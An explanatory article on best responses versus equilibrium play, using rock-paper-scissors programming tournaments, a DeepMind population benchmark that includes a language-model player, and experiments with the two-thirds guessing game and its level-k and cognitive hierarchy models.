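# Best response to a population versus equilibrium play

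## Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

In most games no strategy is best against everyone, so a player must choose what to aim for. One option is a best response, the strategy that does best against the opponents as they play now. Another is equilibrium play, which doesn't require predicting what the opponents will do and, in some games, guarantees a minimum average result against any of them. Card players and video-game professionals face this choice, as do researchers who train game-playing AI systems and must decide which opponents a system should practise against.

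Rock-paper-scissors is enough to illustrate the difference. A win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose that half the players in a club choose rock, a quarter choose paper and a quarter choose scissors. A newcomer who plays paper beats the half who choose rock and loses to the quarter who choose scissors, earning 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 points a round on average. Rock wins and loses equally often and earns 0, while scissors earns −0.25, so the newcomer should play paper every time.

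That answer holds only while the club keeps playing the same way. Someone who notices the newcomer's habit will switch to scissors and win a point every round, so one round against that person cancels the average profit from four ordinary ones. If a fifth of the club does this, the average profit falls to 0 (0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0). A player who instead chooses each move at random with probability one third wins, draws and loses equally often against any opponent, and so averages 0. But this player also averages 0 against the original club, where always playing paper would earn a quarter of a point a round.

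### Strategies, payoffs and populations

The payoff matrix of a game lists what a player earns for every combination of moves. For rock-paper-scissors it looks like this, with the player's own move on the left and the opponent's along the top:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing moves. In rock-paper-scissors it is little more than the move itself, but John von Neumann, whose 1928 paper laid the foundation of game theory, wanted a definition that would also cover chess and bridge. In his definition, a strategy fixes in advance what the player will do in every situation that could arise (Kjeldsen 2001, *John von Neumann’s Conception of the Minimax Theorem*). The whole game can then be treated as a single simultaneous choice of strategies, with payoffs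 averaged over chance events such as dice rolls and card deals. Machine-learning researchers call a strategy a "policy".

A pure strategy involves no randomness on the player's part. A mixed strategy picks among pure strategies with fixed probabilities, and von Neumann pictured the player drawing a number from an urn. If one player mixes with probabilities *x* and the opponent with probabilities *y*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the matrix entry in row *i* and column *j*, the first player's expected payoff is

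*u*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ.

The same formula works for a population, meaning the set of strategies a player may meet and the frequency of each. The numbers in *y* can describe one opponent who randomises 50/25/25, or a club in which half the members always play rock. John Nash made this point in his 1950 doctoral thesis, in a passage that was largely unknown for decades. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) quotes it at length. Nash imagined a large pool of people for each role in the game, with chance deciding who meets whom. The participants need not be clever or even know the full rules, as long as they gather experience of which strategies do well. The equivalence depends on meeting strangers, because in a long match against one person it matters a great deal whether that person randomises or always plays rock.

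A best response to *y* is any strategy that does at least as well against *y* as every alternative:

BR(*y*) = { *x* : *u*(*x*, *y*) ≥ *u*(*x*′, *y*) for every strategy *x*′ }.

Osborne (2002) stresses in *Nash Equilibrium* that best responses form a set, because several strategies can tie for best. The set always contains at least one pure strategy, because a mixed strategy earns the weighted average of its pure strategies' payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So a player facing a population that will not change never needs to randomise. Randomising protects a player from opponents who can respond.

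In rock-paper-scissors, let *r*, *p* and *s* be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the population. Rock earns *s* − *p* on average, paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. These payoffs sum to zero, so at least one is positive unless the shares are all equal. Paper is a best response whenever rock's share is at least a third and scissors' share is at most a third. If half of the club's rock players switch to paper, the shares go from 50/25/25 to 25/50/25. Paper then earns nothing, and scissors, previously the worst choice, earns +0.25.

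### When one strategy is best against everyone

Some games have a best strategy that requires no knowledge of the opponents. One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the others do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to stay quiet or inform on the other. In Osborne's version, a suspect who informs gets 3 instead of 2 if the other stays quiet, and 1 instead of 0 if the other informs. Informing therefore strictly dominates staying quiet and is the best response to every possible population of suspects, even though both would get 2 instead of 1 if both stayed quiet.

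Weak dominance is a slightly weaker condition, requiring a strategy to do at least as well as the alternative in every case and better in some. In Osborne's example of a two-candidate election, switching a vote to one's preferred candidate can never make that candidate lose and occasionally decides the result, so voting for one's favourite weakly dominates voting for the rival.

Schlag (2020) points out in *How to Play Out of Equilibrium* that a strategy cannot be a best response to everything the other players might do unless it is weakly dominant. In rock-paper-scissors, each move is the unique best response to one of the others, so none is weakly dominant.

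A strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so a player can discard it without knowing anything about the opponents. Nash (1951) notes in *Non-Cooperative Games* that eliminating one player's dominated strategies can make more of another player's strategies dominated, which allows further rounds of elimination.

### Nash equilibrium

When no strategy dominates, each player's best choice depends on the others' choices, and theirs depend on it in turn. Nash's answer was to look for strategies that fit together. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, the strategies *s*\* form an equilibrium if

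*u*ᵢ(*s*\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ) for every player *i* and every alternative *s*ᵢ,

where *s*\*₋ᵢ stands for the equilibrium strategies of everyone except *i*. No player can gain by being the only one to change.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. The 1951 paper has a second proof, which starts from any set of mixed strategies. For each player, it calculates how much more each pure strategy would earn than the player's current mixture, counting zero if it would earn less. It then adds these gains to the player's probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one. In the club example, if both players use 50/25/25, each earns 0. Paper would earn 0.25 more, and the other two moves would earn nothing extra. The probabilities go from 0.50,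 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25, which rescale to 40/40/20.

This procedure is a continuous map from the space of possible strategies to itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any such map leaves at least one point unchanged. Every mixture contains some pure strategy that earns no more than the mixture's average. If another of the player's pure strategies earned more than that average, the rescaling would shrink the first strategy's share, and the point would move. So at an unchanged point no player can gain by switching strategies, which makes it an equilibrium.

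In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Either player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by randomising evenly, and the game is zero-sum, so both must earn 0 in equilibrium. Against any uneven mixture, some move earns more than 0, so neither player can use an uneven mixture in equilibrium. Equilibria in more complex games can be less obvious. For a three-player poker game with one-card hands, Nash found a single equilibrium, in which the first player opens the betting on a high card only about 31 per cent of the time.

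The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a way to reach one. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) note that repeating Nash's adjustment fails to converge to an equilibrium, and they prove that the same is true of every adjustment rule that meets a minimal set of requirements. Real populations can also get stuck. The economist Jörgen Weibull, one of the speakers Kuhn and colleagues brought together, pointed out that people who only imitate strategies already in use will never take up one that nobody plays, however well it would do, so a group of imitators who all start with rock will keep playing rock.

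The existence of an equilibrium does not mean that a player should play an equilibrium strategy. Osborne separates two assumptions in the theory, that each player chooses the best action given some belief about the others and that all of these beliefs are correct. If a player's belief is wrong, the equilibrium action may not be best, because in most games it is best only when the other players choose their equilibrium actions too.

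### The minimax theorem

In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, there is a much stronger reason to play an equilibrium strategy. Von Neumann found it more than twenty years before Nash's work. Suppose one player must announce a strategy *x* before the opponent chooses a strategy *y*. The opponent will choose the *y* that hurts the announcer most, so the announcer should choose the *x* with the best worst case. This guarantees a payoff of max min *u*(*x*, *y*), with the maximum taken over *x* and the minimum over *y*. If the opponent must announce first, they can hold the other player to min max *u*(*x*, *y*).

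With pure strategies the order matters enormously. Whoever announces "rock" loses, so in rock-paper-scissors the two quantities are −1 and +1. Now let the players announce probabilities and keep the actual draw secret. Announcing "one third each" costs nothing, and both quantities become 0. Von Neumann proved that this always happens. In every finite two-player zero-sum game

maxₓ minᵧ *u*(*x*, *y*) = minᵧ maxₓ *u*(*x*, *y*) = *v*,

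where *x* and *y* range over mixed strategies. The number *v* is the value of the game. The first player has a strategy that earns at least *v* on average against every opponent, and the second has one that holds every opponent to *v* at most.

These strategies are exactly the Nash equilibrium strategies of the game. Nash also showed that in two-player zero-sum games, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, and any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. A player can therefore choose any equilibrium strategy without needing to know which one the opponent has chosen.

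In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average. This is popularly summarized as "cannot lose", but the player can still lose a short match by bad luck. The value is also 0 only when the rules treat both players alike, and it is negative for a side they disadvantage. Swapping sides half the time brings the guaranteed average back to 0.

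### Exploitability, and the difference between not losing and winning

The theorem supplies a natural measure of risk. The exploitability of a strategy is how far below the value of the game it falls against the opponent that does best against it:

exploitability(*x*) = *v* − minᵧ *u*(*x*, *y*).

Kjeldsen lists the consequences that von Neumann drew from the theorem, and one of them is that every strategy outside the optimal set earns less than *v* against some opponent. So equilibrium strategies have exploitability 0, and all others have a positive number. The figures for the rock-paper-scissors club are as follows:

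| Strategy | Average payoff against the club | Worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| 50/25/25, like the club | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strategy that wins the most has the highest exploitability in the table, and the strategy that cannot lose on average has the lowest. Critics have called the minimax solution too defensive because it is the best a player can do in the worst case, which may not be the case the player faces. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, but a player loses that much only if someone in the club starts answering with scissors. A player can also mix the two strategies, giving up a little safety for a little extra gain, as poker programs do.

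Equilibrium play can profit from some of an opponent's mistakes. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "forfeit", which lost to the other three, the equilibrium would still be to play each original move one third of the time, and anyone playing it would win a point whenever an opponent forfeited. The profit comes from errors that do badly against the equilibrium strategy itself. Playing too much rock is not such an error, because every original move earns 0 on average against an even mixture. For the same reason, "always paper" is a best response to the even mixture. The game theorist John Harsanyi, another speaker at the seminar, remarked that this makes mixed-strategy equilibria potentially unstable, because players lose nothing by drifting away from one until an opponent takes advantage.

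In games with more than two players, or where the players share some interests, Nash equilibria still exist, but an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed payoff whatever the others do. If players each follow a different equilibrium, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Harsanyi thought that two-player zero-sum games had very few real applications outside the military, which makes this a serious limit on what the minimax theorem can justify.

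Some of these games still allow a weaker guarantee. Schlag asks whether a player who knows nothing about the others can always do at least as well as by copying the strategy of the player they replace. Only an equilibrium strategy of the game against copies of oneself can pass this test. Some models of competing firms have a strategy that passes, and for a firm choosing how much to produce, it can be the ordinary equilibrium quantity. Schlag concludes that in games where players mainly need to coordinate, nobody can do well without some idea of what the others will do.

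### The metagame

A strategy can be a plan for an entire game, so the moves of one game can be strategies for another. Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* describes how any two-player game with finitely many moves reduces, in theory, to one in which each player makes a single choice from a list of "master plans". For chess this list is far too long to write down, but one can play a handful of chess programs against each other and record the average results in a payoff matrix. The game with that matrix is a metagame, and a probability distribution over the programs is a meta-strategy. Best responses and equilibria work as before.

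Programs for rock-paper-scissors can beat each other in a cycle, which game theorists call non-transitive. For example, one program might play rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, while a second always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Paper beats the mixing program by an average of 0.25 points a round, scissors beats paper by 1, and the mixing program beats scissors by 0.25. The three can't be ranked from best to worst, but their metagame, in which each player chooses a program, has an equilibrium that uses the mixing program two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth. This mixture plays rock with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and paper and scissors each with probability 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 = 1/3, so it randomises evenly even though none of the programs does.

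Players of card games and competitive video games use "metagame", or "the meta", more loosely to mean the set of currently popular strategies. Someone preparing for a trading-card tournament guesses which decks will be common and chooses cards that beat them, accepting a weaker result against rare decks. This is a best response to a population, and it goes out of date when enough people do the same.

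Whether the newcomer to the club should play paper depends not only on the payoff matrix but also on how accurately the newcomer knows the 50/25/25 split and whether the members will still be playing that way next week. In any other game, what to play likewise depends on who the opponents are and whether they can adapt.

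## Rock-paper-scissors tournaments between programs

Darse Billings, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, tested both aims by inviting programmers to submit programs that play rock-paper-scissors, which he called RoShamBo. He held two tournaments, in September 1999 and July 2000, according to the International Computer Games Association's page *Roshambo*. A match lasted 1,000 rounds, and a program's score was the number of rounds it won minus the number it lost. Each program could see every earlier move in the match but not its opponent's name, and it could not carry memory from one match to the next, so it had to work out during the match what kind of opponent it faced.

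Entrants knew in advance that some opponents would be weak programs, which Billings (2000) called "dummy bots". One always plays rock, another repeats rock, paper and scissors in a fixed order, and a third takes its moves from the digits of pi. The slightly more complex Freqbot2 counts the opponent's moves so far and plays whatever beats the most common one.

### Why random play cannot win

Billings (1999), answering newsgroup questions before the first event in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, refused to accept a program that simply chose at random and wrote that nobody should want to enter one, because it was bound to finish in the middle. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, so the scores in a tournament add up to zero, and a random player scores about 0 against every opponent. If the weak programs finish far below zero, others must finish above it, and so above the random player. Luck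 can't close the gap, because a random player's score in a match typically differs from 0 by about 26 points, while the best programs average more than 200.

Billings distinguished "optimal" play, which can't lose on average, from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses but risks losing to one who out-thinks the player. He warned that drawing every match would not be enough in his tournament.

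The guarantee of random play also requires unpredictable moves. Computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation. The programmer Tim Dierks submitted a program that worked out the state of the generator and won every round against the random player. Billings congratulated Dierks and kept the program out of the official event.

How much a program gains by exploiting its opponents depends on the scoring. Billings planned two formats. In a round-robin, every program meets every other and the size of each win counts, which rewards taking as many points as possible from weak opponents. In the other, the lowest finishers drop out in stages, so the strongest programs end up playing each other and a narrow win is enough. The later website RPS Contest counts only matches won. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a random program wins about 50 per cent of its matches and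 the leaders win 80 to 90 per cent.

A cautious strategy can do well when only the winner of a match counts. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an online essay by a hobbyist who has written such programs, describes one called "Henny", which picks a move at random from the opponent's past moves and plays whatever beats it. If an opponent plays rock 30 per cent of the time, paper 45 and scissors 25, Henny will play paper 30 per cent of the time, scissors 45 and rock 25, and will gain about 0.03 points a round. Always playing scissors would gain 0.15. Over 1,000 rounds that is roughly 30 points against 150, but 30 points is enough to win about nine matches in ten, and Henny's moves are hard to predict. Henny fails to exploit a program that repeats rock, paper and scissors in order, because that program's past moves are evenly split and Henny therefore plays randomly.

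### How Iocaine Powder works

Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won the first tournament. It is named after a poison in *The Princess Bride*, in which two characters try to out-guess each other over a pair of goblets.

The program starts with several predictors, each a simple method for forecasting a move. One guesses at random, and another goes by how often each move has appeared. The rest search the match so far for earlier moments like the present one and forecast whatever came next. For example, if the opponent has just played scissors twice, and has followed two scissors with rock four of the last five times, the forecast is rock.

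The obvious reply to a forecast of rock is paper, but an opponent who expects that reply will play scissors. Iocaine Powder handles this by turning every forecast into several replies, each suited to a different depth of second-guessing. It also runs each predictor on its own past moves, in case the opponent is using a similar method to forecast them. If both forecasts are rock, the six replies are as follows:

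| Forecast | What the opponent might play | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent will play rock | Rock, as forecast | Paper |
| | Scissors, expecting paper | Rock |
| | Paper, expecting rock | Scissors |
| Iocaine Powder will play rock | Paper, to beat rock | Scissors |
| | Rock, expecting scissors | Paper |
| | Scissors, expecting paper | Rock |

The list has only three replies per forecast because the moves form a cycle. An opponent who expects the scissors in the third row will play rock, and the reply to rock is paper, which is where the list began.

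In any single round, the six replies recommend each move exactly twice, so the program tracks how well each reply would have done in the match so far and plays the one that has done best. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the reply in the first row wins every time and soon has the best record. Freqbot2 always plays to beat its opponent's most common move, so the fourth row's reply, which uses a forecast of the program's own moves, beats it. Bédard-Couture and Kharma (2019), in *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, note that Iocaine Powder has a further layer of selection above this one.

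The random predictor is a safeguard. Its record stays close to zero, so it takes over when an opponent is beating all the other predictors. *Iocaine Powder* (2019), a MetaFilter discussion, quotes a comment from the program's source code explaining that a truly random strategy can't lose consistently, so it makes sense to switch to one when losing. The discussion also quotes the code of Phasenbot, the runner-up, whose author had found that second-guessing stops helping after the first couple of steps. If none of the predictors suits the opponent, the deeper replies amount to random play.

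Iocaine Powder won all 25 of the tournaments that Billings ran for the open competition. It also came first in each of six further sets of 25 among the best programs, according to the results report quoted by Boing Boing (2002). Before the event, Randolph Jones had argued in the newsgroup discussion that the contest would come down to luck, because any program that doesn't play randomly is predictable to some other program, and the winner would be whichever one happened to suit the field. Billings replied that a strong program would beat a large field of weaker ones almost regardless of who was in it. Repeating the tournament rules out luck in individual rounds, but the programs stayed the same, so it can't settle whether Iocaine Powder was lucky in its opponents. The second event, where Iocaine Powder finished third, is better evidence because it drew new entries.

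Greenberg, by Andrzej Nagorko, won that time. It kept Iocaine Powder's design and added predictors, with more advanced ways of matching the present situation to earlier ones.

### Measuring both aims at once

More than twenty years later, a group mostly at Google DeepMind used the old entries to test modern learning methods. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 programs, 25 that people had entered and 18 that Billings had supplied. Each program played 1,000 matches against every other.

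The benchmark has two measures. If *g*(*i*, *j*) is program *i*'s average score in a match against program *j*, then

population return of *i* = (1/43) Σⱼ *g*(*i*, *j*),

within-population exploitability of *i* = maxⱼ *g*(*j*, *i*).

Population return is *i*'s average score against an opponent drawn at random from the 43. Within-population exploitability is the highest average score that any of the 43 gets against *i*.

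| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 | 3.6 | 284.5 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.0 | 5.0 | 250.0 |
| PopRL, trained on the 43 programs and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Uniform random play | 0.0 | 9.3 | −9.3 |
| R-NaD, an equilibrium-seeking learner | about 0 | 20 to 40 | −50 to −25 |
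| Always rock | −610.2 | 1,000.0 | −1,610.2 |

Uniform play should have an exploitability of 0. Its measured exploitability is 9 because the score is the highest of 43 averages, each of which includes some luck.

Greenberg is close to the ideal on both measures. It earns 288 points a match from the population, and no member of the population beats it by more than 4. It may still be far from unexploitable in the sense of the previous section, because the worst possible opponent may not be among the 43. To see how much this matters, Lanctot and colleagues trained learning programs to beat each of the 43 individually. The best of these exploiters won an average of 420 points a match, while the best opponent already in the population won 316. They also trained neural networks to forecast each program's next move from the last 20 rounds. For the human entries, the forecasts were right between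 48 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The forecasts were made on matches against other programs, so they don't measure how many points an opponent could win, but they show that the entries are far from random.

A strategy can be very exploitable in principle and still rarely be exploited. Perry Friedman, who took part in the newsgroup discussion, ran a rock-paper-scissors program online that chose only its first move at random, so anyone who knew its rules could have predicted the rest. Of the 43 people who had played it for 500 rounds, only 16 had a positive score, even though the site kept each person's best result.

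### What the subtraction assumes

Lanctot and colleagues rank players by subtracting exploitability from population return. The two are in the same units, points per match, and subtracting them treats a point of average winnings as worth exactly as much as a point lost to the worst opponent. This gives the same ranking as supposing that a player meets a random member of the population half the time and its worst opponent in the population the other half. Someone who thinks the worst opponent will turn up with probability *q* should instead compare

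(1 − *q*) × population return − *q* × exploitability.

The choice of *q* can change the ranking. PopRL earns 3 points more than Iocaine Powder against the population but loses 6 points more to its worst opponent, so it ranks higher when *q* is below about one third. Greenberg does better than both on each measure, so it ranks above them for any *q*.

Random play moves much further. It ranks 27th of 43 on population return, in line with Billings's prediction, but 17th after the subtraction, passing ten programs with higher returns. One of them, Predbot, wins 167 points a match on average but loses 268 to its toughest opponent. Whether Predbot is worse than random play depends on how likely it is to meet that opponent. Lanctot and colleagues say that other uses might call for weighting the two measures differently.

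### Programs that learn

The learning methods in the benchmark differ mainly in which opponents they train against. Several use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries moves and gradually favours those that bring higher rewards. When Lanctot and colleagues trained such programs only against another learner of the same type, none earned more than 18 points a match from the population, and many were highly exploitable. A learner that remembered the last 10 rounds ended up playing almost randomly, with a return of about −0.5 and an exploitability of 9. Learners trained this way never face a program that always plays rock, so their training does little to teach them how to beat one.

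R-NaD (Regularized Nash Dynamics) is designed to find an equilibrium directly. It changes the rewards to pull the learner towards a reference strategy, lets play settle, makes the result the new reference and repeats. DeepMind researchers had used it to play the board game Stratego. Here it found a strategy that is hard to exploit, and for that reason it earned almost nothing from the weak programs.

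Another family of methods adjusts its play by regret, the difference between what a player has earned and what some alternative would have earned. One of these methods exploited the population better when it looked for finer patterns, but it also became more exploitable. When it ignored the order of moves, it earned 63 points a match and had an exploitability of 22. Keeping separate records for each combination of moves in the previous round raised its return to 168 and its exploitability to 48. Going back two rounds added only 6 points to its return but more than doubled its exploitability, to 100.

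Lanctot and colleagues reduced the problem with a different change, letting the method choose among a few simple rules, such as repeating the opponent's last move or playing the move that beats its own last move. With this change, the method had a return of 157 and an exploitability of only 16. Like Iocaine Powder, it chose among rules by their past success.

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022, had no training on the task. The researchers gave it a short description of the game and the moves so far, took its forecast of the opponent's next move and always played the move that beats it. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, came fourth when ranked among the original programs. A version with 7 billion parameters earned almost as much, 199 points against 201, but had an exploitability of 165 instead of 46. Chinchilla's play did not allow for opponents anticipating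 its reply, and it lost to Greenberg by 40 points a match and to Iocaine Powder by 29. Much stronger language models have appeared since, so these figures don't show how current ones would score.

In each training match, the best learner, PopRL (Population Reinforcement Learning), faced another PopRL agent with a fixed probability and otherwise one of the 43 programs. It learned to exploit the programs, while the other agent was also learning and could exploit any weakness this created. The idea comes partly from restricted Nash response, a method developed for poker. PopRL also had to guess which of the 44 possible opponents it was facing, which encouraged it to recognise their habits. Its return of 258 was slightly higher than Iocaine Powder's but 30 points below Greenberg's.

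### Opponents the learner has not met

PopRL's score comes from the same 43 programs it trained on, so it may partly reflect familiarity with those opponents. Lanctot and colleagues tested for this with a simpler learner that trained only against the programs, not against a copy of itself. After training on all 43, it earned 220 points a match against them. When it trained on 33 programs and was tested on the other 10, over 50 different choices of the 10, it earned only 120 to 130, about what the 18th-place program earns against the whole field. Training it to identify its opponent as well raised the result by 11 to 16 points. Lanctot and colleagues did not report the same test for PopRL.

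A score of 120 is still far better than the 0 of random play, so some of what the learner picked up carries over to new opponents. The forecasting networks showed a similar pattern. After training on matches among 30 of the programs, they correctly forecast 69 per cent of moves in those matches and 56 per cent in matches among the remaining 13. Accuracy fell when the program being forecast was unfamiliar, even if its opponent was familiar, but fell only slightly when just the opponent was unfamiliar.

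Egnor had a harder version of this problem, because he wrote Iocaine Powder knowing only some of the weak programs, which Billings had published before the first tournament. The program averaged 255 points a match against this field, about twice what the learner earned from programs it had not trained on. Iocaine Powder's predictors use the moves of the current match, so they don't depend on earlier matches against the same opponent.

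## The guessing game: when the equilibrium answer loses

In the guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a fixed prize. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player breaks even on average against any opponent. Naming 0 in the guessing game has no such guarantee when there are three or more players, and in experiments it usually loses.

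Economists also call the guessing game the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which entrants guess which faces the other entrants will judge the most beautiful. An entrant's own taste is irrelevant, because winning depends on predicting what the other entrants will guess, and they are trying to do the same. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) quote Keynes's passage in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*.

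### Why the equilibrium is 0

The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and naming 66.7 is always at least as good as naming anything higher. If all the players see this, nobody will name a number above 66.7. The target then can't exceed 44.4, which rules out every number above that. Each further round of elimination multiplies the limit by two thirds, so after *n* rounds it is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ. The limit drops below 1 after 12 rounds, and 0 is the only number that is never eliminated.

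When everyone names 0, they share the prize. If one player in a group of *n* switches to a higher number *x*, the target rises only to 2*x*/(3*n*), which is closer to 0 than to *x*, so that player loses.

Every round of elimination after the first adds an assumption about the other players. The second requires that they avoid numbers above 66.7, the third that they expect others to do so, and so on. If these assumptions fail and the average is 36, the target is 24, and any guess between 0 and 48 is closer to it than 0 is. If the other 17 players in a group of 18 average 36, the best guess is 23.5, slightly under 24 because a player's own low guess pulls the average down.

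With only two players, naming 0 wins or ties whatever the other player does. The target is a third of the sum of the two numbers and their midpoint is half of the sum, so the lower number is always closer to the target.

### Students and newspaper readers

The economist Rosemarie Nagel brought the game into the laboratory in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Groups of 15 to 18 undergraduates at the University of Bonn had about five minutes to choose a number, and the winner received 20 German marks. Their first-round choices averaged 36.7, which put the target at 24.5, and nobody chose 0. In other sessions the target was half of the average, and the students' choices averaged 27.1.

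Each group played four rounds, seeing the results of each before starting the next, and the numbers fell from round to round. Camerer and colleagues describe the same movement towards 0 in other groups that play repeatedly. If everyone named the previous round's target, the average would go from 36.7 to 24.5, 16.3 and 10.9. In rock-paper-scissors, players who keep responding to each other's last move cycle through the moves, but here they approach the equilibrium. Even so, a player who named 0 throughout would miss the fourth target by about 7.

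In 1997 the game reached much larger groups. The economist Richard Thaler ran a contest in the *Financial Times*, Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel ran one in the Spanish business daily *Expansión*, and Reinhard Selten and Nagel ran one in the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, compared the results:

| Contest | Entrants | Average | Winning number |
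|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

The *Financial Times* accepted only whole numbers, and *Expansión* started its range at 1, so the equilibrium there was 1. Readers had a week or two to think, and about 13 per cent named the equilibrium number. In groups of game theorists and economists, the share was between 20 and 40 per cent.

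Many readers who worked out the equilibrium decided against playing it. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 comments from *Spektrum* entrants who had described the whole argument down to 0. Of these entrants, 21 chose 0 or 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers to allow for people who reasoned less far, but 19 of them stayed below 10, so most still overestimated how far others would reason.

Testing the game on other people worked better. Another 21 *Spektrum* entrants reported trying it first on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them, compared with 14 per cent of all entrants, submitted a number between 12 and 17, the range that contains all three winning numbers. One reader ran the game on the internet with 150 players, and the winning number was 14.81. The reader entered 14.2 in the magazine's contest and narrowly lost to 14.7.

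An *Expansión* entrant tried to change the population instead, by asking friends by email to enter 100 so that a high number would win. With that many entrants, each extra entry of 100 raises the target by little more than 0.01, and Nagel and colleagues found that such schemes had almost no effect.

### Level-k reasoning

The most popular numbers in all three contests were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium. Level-k models explain these peaks by sorting players according to how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, and the usual assumption is that such players spread evenly over the range and average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and names two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be at level 1 and names 22.2. In general, a player at level *k* names

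50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which gives 14.8 at level 3 and 9.9 at level 4.

Suppose 30 per cent of a large group are at level 0, 40 per cent at level 1 and 30 per cent at level 2. The average is 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 33.3 + 0.3 × 22.2 = 35, and the target is 23.3. The level-2 players miss it by about 1, while a newcomer at level 3 would miss by 8.5 and one who guessed the equilibrium answer of 0 would miss by 23.3. In this group, two steps of reasoning give the best guess of any level, and each further step makes the guess worse.

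### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-2 player is wrong to think that everyone else is at level 1. Camerer and colleagues proposed a model in which players allow for a mixture of less sophisticated opponents. The share of the population that takes *k* steps of reasoning follows a Poisson distribution,

*f*(*k*) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / *k*!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes *k* steps believes that all the others take fewer, but has the right proportions among those. The believed share of players who take *h* steps is therefore *f*(*h*) divided by the sum of *f*(0) to *f*(*k* − 1).

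With τ = 1.5, 22.3 per cent of players take no steps and 33.5 per cent take one. A two-step player sees only these two groups, in the proportions 40 to 60, and expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40. Two thirds of that is 26.7. The remaining rows follow in the same way, taking two thirds of the expected average as each player's best response:

| Steps | Share of players | Average the player expects | Number named | Level-k equivalent |
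|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | none | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 5% | 34.3 | 22.8 | 9.9 |
| 5 or more | 2% | about 33.6 | about 22.4 | 6.6 or less |

The average guess across the whole population is 33.5, so the target is 22.3. In the level-k model, guesses keep falling towards 0 as players take more steps. In the cognitive hierarchy model, they settle near 22, because players who take more steps have a more accurate picture of the population. The most sophisticated players in this model therefore best-respond to the actual population. Deep Cognitive Hierarchies, an algorithm for training game-playing agents, is named after the model.

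### How well the models predict

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of guessing-game results and found a median of 1.61. They suggest using 1.5 for an untested game, because values between 1 and 2 also fit the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds. The model also explains why people come close to equilibrium in some games. For example, when players must decide at the same time whether to enter a market with room for only some of them, about as many enter as equilibrium predicts, even on the first attempt.

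The cognitive hierarchy model does badly on the two-player guessing game. It predicts that anyone who takes at least one step of reasoning will name 0, which is 78 per cent of players when τ = 1.5. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play two versions of the game, and only 16 named 0 in either. The others did not see that the lower number always wins, and the model does not allow for that at any number of steps.

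Both models also depend heavily on what level-0 players do, which neither explains. Camerer and colleagues call the even spread a placeholder. A researcher who can pick the starting point after seeing the data can explain almost any result. For example, Nagel's average of 36.7 is one step from a starting point of 55 and two steps from 83. Starting points may also vary with the wording of the instructions. The *Financial Times* illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 won, and its readers chose numbers above 50 much less often than readers of the other two publications.

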